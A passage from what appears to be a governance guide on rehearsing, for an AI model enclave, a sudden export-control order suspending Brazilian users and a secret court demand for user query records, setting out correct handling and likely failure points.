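Suppose the enclave in Virginia has been open for a year and has 90 users, nine of them Brazilian. At 5:21 pm on a Friday, the time the June letter reached Anthropic, an outside lawyer playing the part of BIS emails the director to say that, effective immediately, any Brazilian national needs a licence to use the model, wherever they are.

The letter should be as vague as the real one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complains that the government gave no specific details of its concern.

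Within an hour, the person on call should suspend the nine users and the Brazilian biochemist who checks results, and cancel their running jobs. The letter doesn't say whether it covers a Brazilian with permanent residence in Portugal, so the operator should suspend that person for the weekend and ask BIS on Monday. The operator should tell everyone it suspends which rule applies to them and when they will hear more, and should have licence applications ready to send.

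The most obvious failure is shutting everyone out because the login system can't sort people by nationality. If the bar lasted 18 days, as the June cut-off did, this would cost 1,620 researcher-days instead of 162. Other failures are easier to miss:

- A queued job sends a Brazilian user her table on Saturday morning, which may be an illegal export.
- The system goes by place of birth and locks out an American who was born in Recife.
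- The biochemist was the only person on duty who could check results.

A Swiss foundation should include the developer in the exercise. The letter would probably go to Virginia, and if the developer holds the key to the weights, it might respond by withholding the key. All 90 users would then lose the model, even if the foundation can sort them well. The contract needs to require the developer to try a partial suspension first, where the order allows one.

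Running the exercise again with all foreigners barred tests the backup model. If the model takes a week to start, or nobody has checked its export status, the operator can't rely on it as a backup.

### Rehearsing a secret demand for records

The outside lawyer serves a mock court order on whoever answers the enclave's general email address. The order demands six months of queries from an invented user in São Paulo and forbids the operator to tell him about it. Only the director and the operator's own lawyer know that it is an exercise.

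The employee should pass the order to the operator's lawyer and discuss it with nobody else. The lawyer then checks with the court that the order is genuine, stops the automatic deletion of the records it covers, and hands over only those records. She logs what she sent and sets a date to check whether the secrecy requirement has ended, so that the operator can tell the user.

The exercise fails if the employee asks about the order in the staff chat, because in a real case the suspect might hear of it within hours. It also fails if the operator sends the files of all 90 users, or if that night's deletion run destroys what the court asked for.

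The number of queries the lawyer finds is worth checking. The invented account should contain ten queries for every working day. If the operator deletes queries after 30 days, about 210 should remain, plus anything a reviewer flagged. If she finds 1,250, deletion hasn't been working, and the operator has misled its users about how much a government could obtain.

In Geneva, the mock demand should be an email that appears to come from an American prosecutor. The operator passes if it refers the sender to the authorities in Bern and fails if an employee sends the file.

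A demand that goes to the cloud supplier is harder to rehearse, because in a real case the operator might never hear of it. The operator can still ask the supplier to produce everything it can read about the invented user, and should expect to get back only connection times and file sizes. If the supplier sends readable queries, the encryption doesn't work as the operator thought, and the operator should fix it before admitting the virologist.
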